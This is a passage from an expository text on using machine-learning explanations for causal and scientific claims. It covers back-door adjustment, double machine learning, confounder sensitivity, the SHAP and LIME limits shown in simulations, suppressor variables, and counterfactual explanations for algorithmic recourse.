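The computer scientist Judea Pearl had published a very similar formula in 1993 for calculating the effect of an intervention from observational data. It is called the back-door adjustment:

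E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c)

The left side is the average outcome if we set X to x for everyone. On the right, we take the average outcome among people who have that value of X and the same other features c, then average over all values of c, weighted by how common they are in the whole population. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, show that a partial dependence plot equals this effect under three conditions:

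1. The model is accurate, in the sense that g(x, c) is the true average outcome for people with those features.
2. None of the other features is an effect of X.
3. The other features block every back-door path, which is a route between X and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into X.

Adjusting for a feature blocks a route if the feature is a link in a chain of causes or a common cause of its two neighbors on the route. A collider, a variable that both of its neighbors on the route affect, blocks the route until we adjust for it or for one of its effects.

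Ad spending violates only the first condition. Every back-door path from ad spending runs through usage or upgrades, and the model includes both, so a perfectly accurate model would give a flat curve. The actual model predicts renewals well, but its predictions depend on the wrong feature. So good overall accuracy does not guarantee that a given feature's curve is right.

The second condition fails for sales calls because the calls affect interactions. The curve therefore leaves out any effect the calls have through interactions. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves a related result, that a partial dependence plot shows the direct effect on the model's output of changing one feature while all the others keep their values. The paper therefore proposes a separate plot for the total effect. This plot requires a causal model of how the features affect one another.

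The third condition fails for discounts. More data would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer, because a perfect model of the eight recorded features would still show renewals falling as discounts rise.

Zhao and Hastie also apply the method to real data from 506 areas around Boston to study how air pollution affects house prices. They assume that pollution does not affect the other recorded features, such as crime and the distance to jobs, and that those features block every back-door path. The plots from three models suggest that pollution has little effect on prices until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, when prices drop. Zhao and Hastie do not know whether pollution or a remaining confounder causes this drop, and say that finding out would take further investigation.

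The effect of distance to jobs on Boston house prices depends on whether other features are held fixed. Houses far from the city's employment centers cost more on average, perhaps because there is less crime. When the other features stay the same, however, the model predicts a higher price for houses very close to the centers. This second effect is the relevant one for a family choosing between two otherwise identical areas. Someone asking what moving a whole neighborhood away from the city would do, including to its crime rate, needs the first. Zhao and Hastie conclude that plots of a model's predictions against a feature can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

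### Double machine learning

The company can avoid the mistake about ads by using its models in a different way. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, describe a method that uses machine learning to remove the influence of the confounders and then estimates one effect. For ad spending it has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spending from the possible confounders, and subtract its prediction from what the company actually spent on each customer.
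2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract its prediction from what happened (1 for a renewal, 0 otherwise).
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the remainder from step 2 using the remainder from step 1. The slope is the estimated effect.

Suppose the company would normally spend 0.5 on ads for a customer with Maria's usage and upgrade history, and such customers renew 40% of the time. It spent 0.6 on her, and she renewed. Her remainders are 0.1 for ad spending (0.6 − 0.5) and 0.6 for renewal (1 − 0.4). If ads work, customers who got more ads than their history predicts should also renew more often than it predicts.

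In the simplest version, the outcome is Y = θD + g(C) + U, where D is ad spending, θ is its effect, C is the confounders and U is noise. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) explains that g can be complicated, but the effect of D must be linear.

Estimating g with machine learning and subtracting it from the outcome can leave the estimate of θ biased, because these models shrink or smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting error in g carries over into θ. When we also predict D, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each error is 0.1, the product is only 0.01. A second source of bias is that a model fits the noise in its own training data. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore train the models on one half of the data, calculate the remainders in the other half, then swap the halves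 and average the two results.

Dillon and colleagues apply double machine learning to simulated ad spending and find no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85), which is the right answer. However, a high p-value does not by itself show that an effect is zero. Usage and upgrade history almost determine ad spending. Among customers who match on both, it varies by at most 0.09, on a scale that runs from 0 to nearly 3. With so little variation, the test could miss a useful effect, so the company should check the width of the confidence interval before cutting its ad budget.

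For discounts, the same method estimates a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. Subtracting the predictions cannot remove the influence of product need, because neither model's data includes it.

### Choosing what to adjust for

Dillon and colleagues recommend adjusting for a feature when in doubt. In their view, making an unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split a real effect, whereas omitting a necessary one tends to create a false effect. This advice is reasonable for their simulation, but adjusting for a collider can also create false effects.

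Suppose discounts do not affect renewal, and customers phone the company only if they got a small discount or have decided to leave. A customer who phoned despite getting a big discount must have decided to leave. Among the customers who phoned, those with big discounts are therefore more likely to leave. An analyst who adjusts for phone calls will conclude that discounts make customers leave.

*Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) finds in simulations that double machine learning is sensitive to such "bad controls". The risk grows with the number of features, because nobody can think carefully about each of several hundred columns. According to *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024), researchers cannot tell directly from the data whether a confounder is missing or a control is bad, so they have to argue from their knowledge of the subject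 that neither is the case.

The choice of control variables can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, Gupta and Surendran (2025) used double machine learning to estimate how unresponsive sellers affect sales. When they adjusted only for negative customer perception, unresponsiveness seemed to increase sales. When they also adjusted for out-of-stock and underperforming products, it seemed to reduce sales. They call the second result correct because it has the sign they expected. But nobody knows the true effect in these data, and an analyst who stops adding controls when the answer looks right will usually confirm what they already believed. Customer perception may also be a poor control, because unresponsiveness probably worsens it.

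The choice of learning algorithm can also change the answer. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online platform, and finds that reasonable choices of algorithm can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. It recommends using double/debiased machine learning only after defining the effect and stating the assumptions that connect it to the data.

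### How much a missing confounder can matter

Facebook has far more data about its users than most companies have about their customers. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 randomized ad experiments there to test whether that data is enough to measure an ad's effect without a randomized control group. They first measured each campaign's effect from the experiment. Then they set aside the control group and tried to recover the effect by comparing users who had seen the ad with users who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 features. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ads increased each kind of action.

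| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching but still overstated the effect on final steps almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues think the problem is the data more than the method. Facebook runs an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and it usually doesn't keep the details that determined the winner. Those details affect who sees an ad and are related to who would have bought the product anyway.

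When an experiment is impossible, analysts can at least calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain their result. *confoundvis* (2026), which describes a software package, gives this limit on the bias of a double machine learning estimate:

bias ≤ |ρ| × √(a × b / (1 − b)) × S

Here a is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder explains, and b is the corresponding share for the feature. S is calculated from the remainders, and in the simplest version it is the standard deviation of the outcome's remainder divided by that of the feature's. ρ is the correlation between the confounder's influence on the outcome and its influence on the feature, and setting it to 1 gives the worst case.

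Suppose the company estimates that 10 extra points of discount reduce the renewal rate by 6 points, a slope of −0.6. If the two standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.08, S is 5. If a and b are equal, a confounder that explains about 11% of the remaining variation in both discounts and renewals could account for the whole estimate. Product need could easily be that strong, since in the simulation it explains about a third of the variation in discounts and affects renewal more than any other factor.

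A real company would not know how strong a hidden confounder is, but it could use its recorded features for comparison. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) calculates how the estimated effect of legal aid would change if a hidden confounder were as strong as all the income variables together, or as strong as the variable for whether a private lawyer submitted the application. This makes the assumption easier to discuss, but it does not rule out a stronger confounder that nobody thought to record.

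### What randomness adds

The company does not have to measure product need if it runs an experiment. If it decides by coin toss which customers get a 10% discount and which get 30%, the two groups will have the same average need, apart from chance differences. The company can then compare their renewal rates directly.

Randomization removes the confounding, but detecting a small effect still takes a large sample. According to the simulation's equations, raising the discount from 10% to 30% would increase renewals by only about one percentage point. An experiment would need close to 30,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, far more than the simulation contains.

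Dillon and colleagues mention three methods for cases in which only part of the process is random or nearly so:

- **Instrumental variables.** The company cannot force customers to use a new feature, but it can email a random half of them to suggest it. If the email raises use of the feature by 10 percentage points and renewals by 2, the feature raises renewal by 20 points among the customers whom the email persuaded. This assumes that the email affects renewal only by getting people to use the feature.
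- **Difference-in-differences.** If the company introduces a change in one region before another, it can compare how much renewals changed in each. This assumes that the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
- **Regression discontinuity.** If only customers who bring in more than $5,000 a month qualify for a discount, those just above the line should be much like those just below it. The comparison tells the company about customers near the line, but not necessarily about others.

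Each method substitutes another assumption for the one that the company has measured every confounder. The new assumption is often easier to defend because it concerns a process the company can describe, such as choosing who received an email.

### A score for dividing up an effect

Two methods published in 2026 are intended to describe causes in a form as convenient as a SHAP chart. *CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) starts from a list of actions, such as offering a discount and making a sales call. Its Causal Attribution Score applies the Shapley formula to the combined effect of all the actions on the outcome, rather than to a prediction. It then divides the absolute value of each action's contribution by the sum of these absolute values, so the scores add up to 1.

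Computing CAS requires an estimate of the effect of every combination of actions. Those estimates require well-defined actions, no unmeasured confounders, and enough similar people who received different combinations. CAS is therefore a way to report causal effects, and it comes after the five steps above.

Georgiades and Varnava tested the score on simulated data with three actions, in eight runs of 2,200 cases each. The average error in the scores was 0.107, compared with 0.173 when they estimated the effect of each action separately. The advantage came from interactions between the actions and disappeared when they removed those interactions. But the estimator had access to every confounder in the simulation. The test therefore shows that the score can divide up an effect correctly in favorable conditions, but leaves open whether it works when a confounder such as product need is missing.

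The scores can also hide whether an action helps or hurts. If a discount raises a customer's chance of renewal by 4 points and a sales call lowers it by 4 points, each gets a score of 0.5, although doing both has no net effect. Georgiades and Varnava therefore provide a signed version and advise against choosing actions by the score alone.

A related score, Feature-CAS, describes which people respond most to an action. One study applied it to an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered bonuses to unemployed people who found work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th among the features that predicted how long people were unemployed, but second among those that explained differences in the bonus's estimated effect. The features that best predict an outcome can therefore differ from those that best explain who responds to an action, although the second ranking can't be confirmed here because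 nobody knows the true effect for each person. The estimates were also unstable. For one typical person, the estimated effect on the logarithm of time unemployed was −0.07 in the main analysis, but five reruns with different random splits gave an average of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

### Learning to recognize causes

*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that takes a table of data and estimates a causal effect for every feature, without a causal diagram or a chosen action. The effect is how far the average outcome would move, in standard deviations, if we raised the feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above. FADO uses only the data, so it does not explain a trained model.

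Flaxman and colleagues simulated tables from 11 families of structural causal models, calculated the true effects, and trained the network to predict those effects from the tables. This can work because causes sometimes leave traces in data. In some families, for example, the shape of the scatter plot depends on whether X affects Y or Y affects X. FADO assumes that the real data contain such traces and come from a process like those it was trained on.

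On new simulated tables with five features, linear effects and non-normal noise, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. FADO's correlation fell to 0.83 when there was a hidden confounder. FADO also scored higher than double machine learning, but that comparison is not very informative, because double machine learning is designed for one treatment chosen in advance and Flaxman and colleagues ran it on every feature in turn.

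The results on real data are weaker. One test used data from an experiment in which a retailer emailed a random group of customers. The outcome was whether a customer visited the website, and a noisy copy of it was added to the data as an extra column. Changing the copy could not make anyone visit, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. It estimated the email's effect at −0.01, while the effect measured in the experiment was 0.22. Another test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose true effects are known from experiments. FADO's largest estimate, 0.92, was for a passive sensor that has no effect, and its estimate for the blue light was 0.66 instead of 1.70. An ordinary adjustment based on the device's known causal diagram gave an estimate of 0.03 for the sensor.

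FADO did better on 124 real randomized trials, where its estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trials' results. But simply comparing the two groups in a randomized trial already gives the answer. FADO's uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true effect between 39% and 82% of the time, depending on the kind of data, although wider intervals tended to indicate larger errors. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that FADO does not estimate effect sizes accurately. They consider its rankings reliable, but the light tunnel is a clear exception. For now, a ranking from FADO seems most useful as a list of candidates for the five steps.

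Flaxman and colleagues also prove that no amount of training could solve some cases. Suppose X and Y are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.6. If X affects Y, raising X by two standard deviations raises Y by 1.2 standard deviations. If Y affects X, raising X does nothing to Y. Both processes produce the same data. A method that assigns them equal probability will estimate that Y rises by 0.6, which is off by 0.6 either way, and no other method using only those data can guarantee a smaller error in both cases. Telling the processes apart requires knowing how X and Y come about, or changing X and seeing what happens to Y.

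## Using model explanations as evidence in research

Many researchers want to claim only an association. In the simulated company, for example, customers who report more bugs renew more often, even though reporting a bug does not make anyone renew.

A model can depend on a feature in ways that do not match any simple pattern in the population. If a model predicts more renewals for customers who report bugs, it does not follow that those customers renew more often.

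### The review of 181 business studies

Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers, 56 of them from leading journals, and found that business researchers often take this step. Human readers and a language model, GPT-5.2, each classified the papers, and Wang's team reread the ones where the two disagreed.

Nearly all the papers (97.8%) used the explanations to say how important features were, and 75.4% used them to say in which direction features worked. Both kinds of statement can be purely about the model. Across the sample, 42.5% of papers treated the explanations as evidence about the outcome itself. The rate was 16.1% in the leading journals, so it was about 54% in the rest.

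For a paper to be labeled as misuse, the language model had to find passages that drew advice for managers directly from the explanations, and the paper could not say that its explanations applied only to the model. But the paper did not have to use causal language. "X is associated with higher Y" also counted as misuse if Y was the real outcome. Some of these papers may therefore have made true claims that their authors could have supported with a different analysis of the data. The review shows that many authors relied on the wrong kind of evidence, but it does not show how often their conclusions were wrong.

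### Testing explanations against a known truth

To study that question, Wang and colleagues simulated data from equations they had chosen, and scored the explanations in two ways.

Direction alignment tests one feature at a time by raising or lowering it by a set amount in a given case while the other features stay unchanged. The explanation has the direction right if the feature's SHAP value and the output of the true equation both rise, both fall, or both hardly move. For LIME, the change in SHAP value is replaced by the feature's coefficient multiplied by the step size. The score is the proportion of correct comparisons over many cases and step sizes.

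Strength alignment compares two rankings of the features. One comes from applying SHAP to the trained model and the other from applying SHAP to the true equation, and both rank features by their average absolute SHAP value. The score is the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (k(k² − 1))

Here k is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. If an explanation ranks four features correctly except for swapping the top two, Σ d² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Scores range from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

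Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases, one for each combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of features | 10, 20, 30 |
| Correlation between one pair of features | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Squared terms in the true equation | 0, 5, 10 |
| Interactions between features | 0, 5, 10 |

The researchers trained several types of model on each dataset and explained the best one. On average, both scores were high, and SHAP did better than LIME, but some datasets scored much lower. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment both fell to about 0.5, which for direction is no better than tossing a coin. Someone with a single real dataset doesn't know the true equation, so they can't check whether theirs is one of the low-scoring ones.

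More accurate models had better explanations. Between 70% and 90% accuracy, SHAP's direction alignment was about 0.10 higher for each additional 5 percentage points of accuracy. But high accuracy did not guarantee a good score.

Correlation between features hurt SHAP's results more than any other property of the data, partly because of how the simulation was designed. In 27 of the 81 datasets, the correlation was 1, so two columns were identical. Suppose their true coefficients are +0.8 and −0.5. The data determine only the sum, 0.3, and an accurate model can assign all of it to either column. No method could recover the two coefficients, so this failure is not specific to SHAP. In other respects the simulation was easier than real research, with very little random noise, only one pair of correlated features and no missing causes.

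### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Identical columns are an extreme case of the Rashomon effect, in which many different functions fit limited or noisy data almost equally well. An explanation describes only the function that the researcher happened to train.

For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another, and ranked each model's features by SHAP. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Most disagreements were smaller. On average, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest rank was about 10% of the number of features, or two places in a dataset with 20 features.

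Researchers can make this comparison with real data because it does not require the true equation. Wang and colleagues tested whether the comparison also indicates when an explanation is right. They measured explanation agreement as the average correlation between the models' rankings, and prediction agreement as how often two models give a case the same label. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the two alignment scores.

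| Tool | Kind of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When accurate models rank the features in similar ways, the ranking is therefore more likely to be right. Agreement between models is a much weaker guide to direction. Averaging the explanations of all ten models did not remove the bad cases either. The paper's main text says that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but its appendix says that averaging made it worse.

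Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses, then test those hypotheses with other methods. One study they recommend used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurant survival, then estimated the effects of those features with a method designed for causal questions.

### A sensor that carries no signal

Every accurate model may rely on a suppressor variable, which has no association with the outcome, like the weight of the clothes in the body-weight example. Agreement between models therefore doesn't prove that a variable is associated with the outcome.

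Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example in which two sensors record brain activity while someone imagines moving the left or the right hand. Sensor A reads +1.5 on average for one hand and −1.5 for the other. Sensor B reads 0 on average for both, so by itself it can't be used to tell which hand the person is imagining moving.

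Both sensors also pick up correlated noise, with a variance of 1.02 at A and 0.15 at B and a covariance of −0.30. If a and b are the two readings, the best estimate of the noise in a is (−0.30/0.15) × b, or −2b. Subtracting this estimate from a gives the score a + 2b, and the best possible classifier chooses the hand by the sign of this score. It is wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 7% for a classifier that uses sensor A alone. The score gives sensor B twice the weight of sensor A, although only A carries a signal.

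Suppose that A reads 0.9 and B reads 0.3. The estimated noise in A is −0.6, so the corrected score is 1.5. We can divide the credit for this score in several ways:

| Measure | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1.32 | 0.18 |
| Average score among recordings with the same reading on this sensor | 1.14 | 0 |

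Even the conditional Shapley value gives B some credit, and only the last row of the table gives it none. Learning B's reading first leaves the expected score at 0, while learning it after A's reading raises the expected score from 1.14 to 1.5. B's credit is the average of these two changes, 0.18.

Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a model's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. For linear models, they offer a correction that replaces each weight with a number proportional to the covariance between the sensor and the score. This covariance is 2.67 for A and 0 for B. Brain researchers have adopted the correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, both use it before interpreting their models.

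The problem affects most explanation tools. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a general version of the two-sensor example. LIME, Integrated Gradients, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations all give the suppressor a role. So does permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values increases a model's errors.

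*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that changing the quantity a suppressor measures may not even change the model's prediction. If a person puts on a heavier coat, their dressed weight and the weight of their clothes rise by the same amount, so the model's estimate of body weight stays the same.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that an explanation method can serve scientific discovery only if it never assigns importance to a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome. This requirement seems too strict. Sensor B is associated with the hand once we know A's reading, and this association is in the recordings, not just in the model. Among recordings in which A reads 0.9, B averages about +0.18 for one hand and −0.71 for the other.

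Or suppose a disease affects people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population has each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine who gets it. A method that met the requirement could not assign importance to either variant, even though researchers hope machine learning will find this kind of interaction.

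### Opacity and the link to the world

Philosophers disagree about what keeps an accurate model from helping us understand the world. Sullivan argued in 2019 that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. On this view, an opaque network that predicts hand movements from brain recordings could still help us understand the brain if independent research links the recorded activity to movement. An equally opaque network that predicts loan default from the type of phone a borrower uses would help much less, because we have little independent evidence about why the two are correlated.

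Räz and Beisbart criticized Sullivan's position at length in 2022. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman sides with them without repeating their arguments, and adds that a strong link is not enough to produce a new causal explanation.

Buijsman discusses PkANN, a neural network that predicts how matter is distributed across the universe. It was trained on simulations based on the laws of physics, and it reproduces their results to within 1% with much less computation. The philosopher Meskhidze had argued that such a network can help explain why our universe has its particular distribution of matter, by pointing to the relevant values of the cosmological parameters. Buijsman replies that the explanation comes from the physics in the simulations. Someone who had only PkANN would have accurate numbers but no account of what produces them.

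The example of the two brain sensors is another reason not to rely on the link alone. Even with strong evidence that the recordings reflect hand movements, a researcher would need to know how the model uses B and how the two sensors vary together to tell whether B's large weight represents a signal or a correction for noise.

Buijsman is more hopeful about techniques that extract a small set of structural equations from a large network. A researcher proposes a few equations, matches their variables to parts of the network, and then checks whether changing a variable in the equations has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Wu and colleagues did this in 2023 for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of determining whether a price fell between two limits. Equations with at most two intermediate variables captured the model's behavior in 85%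 of test cases.

If the variables are physical quantities, such as carbon dioxide and temperature, the equations extracted from a network are also a hypothesis about the world. Buijsman warns that the network's accuracy does not guarantee that this hypothesis is right. A network trained on confounded data can predict well, and the equations extracted from it will contain the same confounding. Climate networks can also violate the conservation of energy, especially in conditions unlike their training data, and accurate equations for such a network would violate it too. He therefore treats extracted equations as candidates that researchers still have to test with interventions.

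### Estimating a quantity in the population

Researchers can connect a model to the world more directly when they study associations. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that the individual weights of a neural network usually represent nothing outside it. But if training penalizes squared errors, the network as a whole approximates the best possible model, which returns the average outcome among people with the given features. An explanation can then estimate any quantity that we could calculate from those averages and the distribution of the features.

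Their example is a researcher called Laura, who wants to know how language skills and math skills are related among students in Portugal. Her data include grades on a scale from 0 to 20 and many other attributes, such as age and parents' education. A straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone predicts math grades with a mean squared error of 16.0. A neural network that uses all the features reduces the error to 8.9, but its weights do not answer her question. She goes through five steps:

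1. She states the question as a quantity in the population, the average math grade of students with a given Portuguese grade. In symbols, this is E[Y | P].
2. She checks that a perfect model could answer it. A perfect model would return m(X), the average math grade of students with features X. Averaging m(X) over all students with the same Portuguese grade gives E[Y | P], so it could.
3. She picks an explanation method that does this averaging with the model she has. It is called a conditional partial dependence plot and, unlike the ordinary kind, it averages predictions only over students who actually have each Portuguese grade.
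4. She estimates the plot from her data. To have enough students at each grade, she adds copies of their records with the Portuguese grade moved up or down by one, two or three points. This reflects her judgment that grades are about that noisy.
5. She estimates the uncertainty by repeating the training and the averaging on resampled data, and draws a 95% confidence band around the curve.

Laura finds that math grades rise with Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17, where the band is narrow. Outside this range, she has data on few students and the band is wide.

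Most of the uncertainty comes from the model, so a band that treated the trained network as fixed would be much too narrow. Even the wider band assumes that the models learned from many training sets would average out to the perfect model, and nobody can test this. Many algorithms smooth or shrink their estimates by design, so the assumption will often be false, and the band can then be narrow around the wrong curve.

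The procedure removes one source of disagreement between accurate models. If two networks make nearly the same predictions for real students, their conditional plots must be nearly the same, even if the networks use different features. Their marginal SHAP values can still differ, because those values also depend on predictions for unrealistic combinations of features. Freiesleben and colleagues think such differences may interest an auditor looking for faults in a model but not a scientist studying students.

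### Which association claims an explanation can support

Other questions require different quantities, and Freiesleben and colleagues match several of them with existing methods. The last column of the table gives the answers for sensor B.

| Question about the population | Method | Answer for sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| How does the average outcome vary with this feature? | Conditional partial dependence plot | It does not vary |
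| How much worse would the best predictions be without this feature? | Conditional permutation importance | Errors would rise from 1% to 7% |
| How much does this feature reduce errors, averaged over all orders of learning the features? | SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to prediction errors | By 3 percentage points, out of 49 for both sensors together |
| How does the best prediction change with this feature if the others stay the same? | Individual conditional expectation curve, limited to realistic cases | The score rises by 2 for each unit |

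All four answers are correct, and a paper that says only that sensor B "matters" could mean any of the last three. If the paper names the quantity, readers can see which claim the evidence supports. The recordings justify the claim that sensor B improves predictions when combined with sensor A, but the claim that activity at sensor B differs between the two hands is false.

The list does not cover every kind of data. With images, for instance, scientists rarely have questions about individual pixels, and questions about objects are hard to translate into questions about pixels.

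None of these quantities is a causal effect. Laura's curve does not show whether extra tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's math, because students who do well in both subjects may study more. To find out, she would need an experiment or assumptions that let her treat the partial dependence plot as a back-door adjustment.

Laura may not need a model for her own question either. She has every student's actual math grade, so she could average those grades at each Portuguese grade without using the network. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using explanations when a researcher can calculate the quantity more reliably in another way. They think a model is most useful when features are easy to collect but the outcome is expensive to measure or lies years in the future. A model trained on the few cases with known outcomes can then predict the outcomes of the others, as long as those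 are similar to the training cases.

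## Advising people what to change to get a different decision

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know how to get accepted next time. Researchers use the term "recourse" for an action that gets someone a different decision. Most methods for finding recourse start with a counterfactual explanation, which here is a changed version of her application that the model would have accepted.

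### Searching for the nearest accepted form

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turn the usual training procedure around. Instead of adjusting the model's weights to fit past cases, their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one case until the model returns the desired output. It looks for the changed form x′ that minimizes this sum:

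λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the applicant's real form, x′ is the altered form, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term is large if the model's output for x′ is far from y′, and the second is large if x′ is very different from x. The software raises λ step by step, which gives the first term more weight, until the output is close enough to y′.

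The distance needs a common scale, because a change of 1 means something different for income in pounds and for years in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000. The median is £30,000, and their distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, zero, £10,000 and £70,000. The median distance is £10,000, so a £10,000 change in income counts as one unit. The £100,000 income hardly affects this scale. Summing absolute rather than squared changes also tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

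The advice can depend on how the distance between records is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school entrance exam (LSAT) score. The network predicted a below-average grade for one black student. The table shows the record nearest to that student's with an average predicted grade, under each of three distance measures.

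| Distance | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (The student's real record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, no common scale | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, divided by the standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, divided by the MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

A GPA of 5.3 is impossible on the usual four-point scale. The first distance produces it because GPAs span only a few points, so a two-point jump is small compared with the changes in LSAT score that would have the same effect.

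Even with a single distance measure, a complicated model can accept many forms close to the person's real one, and the search may find a different one each time it starts from a new random point. Wachter and colleagues keep the closest, but suggest that several varied answers will often be more useful to the person than one.

They deliberately leave out causal relationships among the features. One use they have in mind is checking a person's data for mistakes, and the omission does no harm there because a typing error in one entry does not alter the others. But they also want counterfactuals to help people get a different result in future, and the omission matters a great deal for that purpose.

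### From a changed form to a changed life

A loan applicant can change her circumstances by doing something such as taking a new job, but she can't edit the lender's records. Her circumstances determine what the lender records, and the records determine the model's prediction. A counterfactual explanation covers only the step from records to prediction. Predicting how her action will change her circumstances requires causal knowledge, which the model does not contain.

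The standard example comes from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020). A bank adds an applicant's salary to five times her savings and lends to her if the total reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has savings of $25,000, so her total is $200,000. If only one entry on the form changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 (33% more) or savings of $30,000 (20% more) to get the loan.

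Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary. Her savings then follow the equation

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects them. For her, U is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her savings rise to 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. (That is 13.3%, which the paper gives as 14%.) If she followed the counterfactual and worked her way up to $100,000, her score would be 262,500, far more than the bank requires.

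The better option also changes. Measured in percentages, the nearest accepted form has 20% more savings, but the smallest sufficient action is the 13% raise.

In this case, following the counterfactual only means changing more than necessary, but in others it can fail to produce the desired prediction. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who want to know how to get a higher predicted yield from a rice paddy. The nearest counterfactual might place the paddy at a higher altitude and leave the temperature unchanged. But on a real hillside the temperature may fall by about 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, so the predicted yield after the move may be no better than before.

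Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the listed changes is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual form only if the features a person changes don't affect any others. They propose searching for the least demanding action instead of the nearest form. For each possible action, the software uses the causal equations to work out the person's new circumstances, as in the salary example, and runs the model on them.

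The answer depends on the equations being accurate. If this applicant spends her raise, her savings stay at $25,000, her score reaches only 210,000, and the bank refuses her again. The equation also leaves out how long saving takes. At a saving rate of 30%, someone who gets a $10,000 raise needs a year to save the extra $3,000.

### What she must leave alone

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) adds two variables to this bank example. The first is the customer's initial deposit, which now serves as U. The second is whether the customer rents a safety deposit box, which customers do once their savings exceed $1 million. Every customer with a box qualifies for a loan. A model could learn this rule and apply it without error to past customers, but it would be absurd to advise an applicant to rent a box in order to get a loan.

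Advice that does name causes can mislead more subtly. Suppose an applicant has an income of $50,000 and an initial deposit of $25,000. Her savings are 15,000 + 25,000 = $40,000 and her score is 250,000, so the bank could truthfully tell her that her income and deposit are enough. She might conclude that she doesn't need so much in savings and spend $20,000 of them. Her score would then fall to 150,000 and the bank would refuse her. Savings of $45,001 would be enough whatever her income, because five times that amount is over the threshold.

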